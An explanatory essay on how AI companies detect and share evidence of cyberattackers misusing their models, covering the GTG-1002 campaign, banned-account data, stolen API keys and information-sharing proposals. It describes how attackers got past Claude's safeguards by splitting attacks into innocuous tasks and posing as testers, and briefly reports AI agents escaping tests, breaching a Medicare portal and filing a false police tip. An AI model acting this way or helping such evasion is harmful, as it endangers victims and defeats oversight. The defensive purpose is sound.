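An attacker's agents can use different code and addresses against each target and still send all their requests to the same AI model. A company that runs that model on its own servers has a record of the whole campaign, which no victim has. If the group in the invented invoice campaign had used an AI agent to write and send its e-mails, the company running the agent's model would have had the list of all 500 firms.

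Such a company can also see failures that nobody at the target noticed. An agent has to read the result of each attempt to decide what to do next, so a refused login or a crashed exploit comes back to the model as text, even if the target kept no log.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

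People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using a stolen password or the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Anthropic never explained how it measured the 80 to 90%, or whether the figure includes the human work of building the system. They add that Anthropic published no evidence for blaming the Chinese state.

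The group had made its requests hard to link to one another. Its software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic said it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests a second. It also fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, which suggests that Claude was sorting through stolen files. Each victim saw only its own share of this activity, while Anthropic gained evidence from every additional target, so trying more targets made the attackers easier to catch.

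Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its report doesn't give the number of accounts banned or organisations notified, or make clear whether Anthropic warned the targets that had kept the attackers out. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude copied and sorted a victim's database in two to six hours, so attackers whose account wasn't banned until the last day had time to do this many times.

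The bans also couldn't remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could presumably continue without Claude.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

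Much of this activity takes place before an attack. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Victims cannot see malware being written, but an AI company can see its model being used to write it and can sometimes act before the first attempt. Attackers can rehearse in private to avoid visible failures, but if they use a hosted model, the company that runs it can see the rehearsal.

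Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the increase. They can't separate these explanations because the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. The score measures how worrying an account was and doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed.

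Counting techniques was a poor way to find the most dangerous attackers. GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the steps of an attack with little human help. Professional security testers also link such steps, often with the same tools, so an AI company that looks for this pattern will flag some of them too. Anthropic now blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, on its most capable models, and has a verification programme for defenders who need help with riskier tasks.

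### What a ban costs an attacker

A banned attacker loses the account and any credit left on it. Accounts therefore belong near the bottom of the pyramid of pain, with IP addresses and domain names. The attacker keeps the stolen data, the tools and usually the notes. GTG-1002's agents documented every stage in files, which made it easy to resume after an interruption. Attackers who store such files on their own machines can load them into a new account or give them to another company's model.

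If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding and each failure had a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker with one account would have a 17% chance of succeeding at least once before being banned. The chance would rise to 52% with four accounts used one after another, and to 91% with 13. The AI company can reduce these chances by learning from each ban. If each ban doubled the chance that any later failure by the same attacker would lead to another ban, an attacker with four accounts would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 52%.

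No one seems to have published how often banned attackers return. Guru and colleagues treat each account as a separate attacker, so a person who came back under a new name would count twice.

There is better evidence that some attackers don't need accounts of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model at the customer's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software searched for keys that companies had exposed by accident, then rotated among them so that its requests mixed with the real owners'. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

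Banning an attacker's own account does not stop them from using stolen keys. Cancelling a stolen key stops its use, but it also cuts off the customer who owns it, and the attacker can switch to another. Some attackers buy access from fraudulent resellers, who replace stolen keys as they run out. If several buyers share a key, the AI company may find it hard to tell which requests belong to the same campaign.

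A ban can set an attacker back further if the attacker depends on the model to rebuild everything else. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic says such a group could, in theory, get past detections faster than defenders write them. If the group lost the model, it would have to rewrite its malware more slowly or find another model that could do it.

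### Work that no single AI company sees

Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 from target selection to data theft because the attackers used its model throughout. It would have seen much less if they had divided the work among several companies' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split requests for malicious code between Claude 3 Opus and Llama 70B, which anyone can download. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either alone. Attackers have already used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together against the Mexican government.

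With the work split this way, one company might see only a request for a network scan and another only a request to repair a login script. Both are ordinary requests from programmers. To see that the same person made both, the companies would have to compare records and find a match, such as a target's name or a piece of code that one model wrote and the other received.

Openly downloadable models are a more basic limit, because people can run them without going through an AI company that could monitor them or ban them. A cloud company might notice unusual activity on machines it rents out, but no outsider can watch a model running on an attacker's own hardware. These models are also now good enough to be useful to attackers. In April 2026 the open model GLM-5.1 beat Claude 4.6 on a test of analysing software flaws, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, and most of the ARTEX attackers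 whom the FBI studied were already using Chinese models.

Some attackers still use hosted models for the hardest parts of an attack. In one campaign, they used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude to assess flaws and run attack tools, so Anthropic could see the most revealing requests. AI companies will see less of this activity if open models continue to improve.

### How late the warnings come

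Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 in November 2025, about two months after detecting the campaign. At Vapor Panda's pace of 18 targets a day, an attacker would reach about 1,100 organisations in those two months. Anthropic had told some partners and victims earlier, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that when companies choose whom to tell in advance, everyone else may get no timely warning.

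The report also contained no addresses, domains or file hashes that other defenders could block. Such indicators might not have helped much, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on free tools that legitimate testers also use. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several groups, though some of the activity it covers dates from December 2025.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common standard for such alerts. It would set deadlines and require companies to name the exact model version, the software that directed it and how the attackers got around its safeguards. Alerts would focus on techniques and tools, which are at the top of the pyramid of pain. Attackers would read the alerts too, so the information would be most useful in the first days.

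AI companies have also been slow to report intrusions by their own agents. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and other companies disclosed more cases of agents escaping their tests, often weeks or months late. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that some of these disclosures came only after independent researchers found the incidents.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, operators of similar portals had no warning that might have led them to check their own systems.

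The second case did even less direct damage. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, as Fortune reported in October. AI companies may watch strangers more closely than their own tests, so these two delays don't measure how quickly the companies catch attackers. A company that runs a model can normally record everything the model does, but someone has to read those records and pass on a warning before they can help protect anyone else.

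In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, asked for comments on a proposal that would set deadlines for such warnings, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would report incidents involving AI agents within fixed times, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. An attacker working at Vapor Panda's pace would attack 54 targets in that time. SAFE would also look for patterns across incidents and publish recommendations.

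The US government is also working on reporting standards, and President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on them on 12 November. CISA, the agency that runs the government's indicator exchange, is not on the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure.

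### Three channels for sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, runs an information exchange for its members. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the exchange covers: weaknesses in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats to the models, including attackers and indicators; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. It defines threats in terms of people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it. GTG-1002 would fit this definition because it tricked Claude, but an attacker who used a model to break into hospitals without tricking the model might not.

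According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have used the exchange to share information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety methods. The *Progress Update* describes the exchange as confidential and designed to comply with antitrust law. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, but it also means that a target gets no warning unless a member passes one on. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that the Forum is small and entirely American, and that its membership rules exclude cloud platforms and other companies that might see attackers running open models.

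The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC, to share information on AI-related security threats across critical industries. Existing ISACs bring together companies in one industry, much like the forum in the invented campaign. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December no opening seems to have been announced.

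IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres rather than creating a new one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry that a government-run centre would depend on uncertain funding and see too little of what happens abroad. They also expect companies to hesitate to give a government their customers' conversations.

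The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), proposed in May 2026, would be run by industry and deal only with attacks by AI agents. AI developers and cloud companies around the world would send it signs of malicious activity, perhaps automatically, and it would look for campaigns that no member could recognise alone. It would then warn the targets, whether or not they were members. No government or company seems to have adopted the proposal, which still lacks a sponsor and a settled form.

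Two existing programmes could serve as models for the ACE. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat fraud, has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it passes on is new to the recipient. In the electricity industry, devices on utilities' networks automatically send traffic records to a central team, under a programme that covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. Both suggest that companies will share on a large scale, but neither has to handle private conversations with an AI model.

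### Privacy, competition and liability

Sharing conversations that contain evidence of an attack could also expose medical details, business plans and other people's personal data. Companies could share only an account's e-mail address and payment details, for example, but wrongly flagging an innocent person would then affect them at every company that received those details. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent customers, many of them probably security testers. A company that shared every flagged account without investigating would therefore mostly be passing on false accusations.

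Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest techniques that let companies search for matches without showing each other the underlying data, though these wouldn't correct a false accusation. They also warn that a break-in at the exchange could show attackers what defenders can detect.

Competition also makes companies cautious about sharing what they see. A company that reports misuse of its model attracts bad publicity and may reveal how its product and safeguards work. If it bans an attacker who then moves to a rival, a warning mainly helps the rival and the people attacked using the rival's model. Bono's argument that companies will share too little applies even more strongly to AI companies, which are often not the targets and so gain little protection from their own warnings. Sharing a list of banned customers also carries antitrust risk, because it could look like an agreement among competitors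 about whom to serve.

The liability objection affects every channel that depends on voluntary disclosure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose damaging details about an incident. An Nvidia executive nevertheless told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance. Other industries have been more concerned. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new council for government and industry lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Health-ISAC's security chief said that companies had relied on those protections to talk openly about their weaknesses.

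The general US information-sharing law covers part of this risk until it expires on 11 December, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues say lawmakers should check whether existing law is enough for an exchange of AI companies' records. In Europe, companies are also unsure how data protection law applies.

Reports of software flaws avoid much of the privacy problem. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and in one month the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days. An AI company that sees this can describe each flaw to the equipment's maker without naming a customer or a victim. A fix released before the attackers use the flaw protects everyone who installs it.

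Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, could handle such reports. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes teams of engineers from industry and government who check, rank and fix the flaws that participants submit. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the clearinghouse also removes duplicates, which would help if several AI companies saw attackers find the same flaw. Participation is voluntary, and companies considering it still have to ask how the programme will handle liability and confidentiality.
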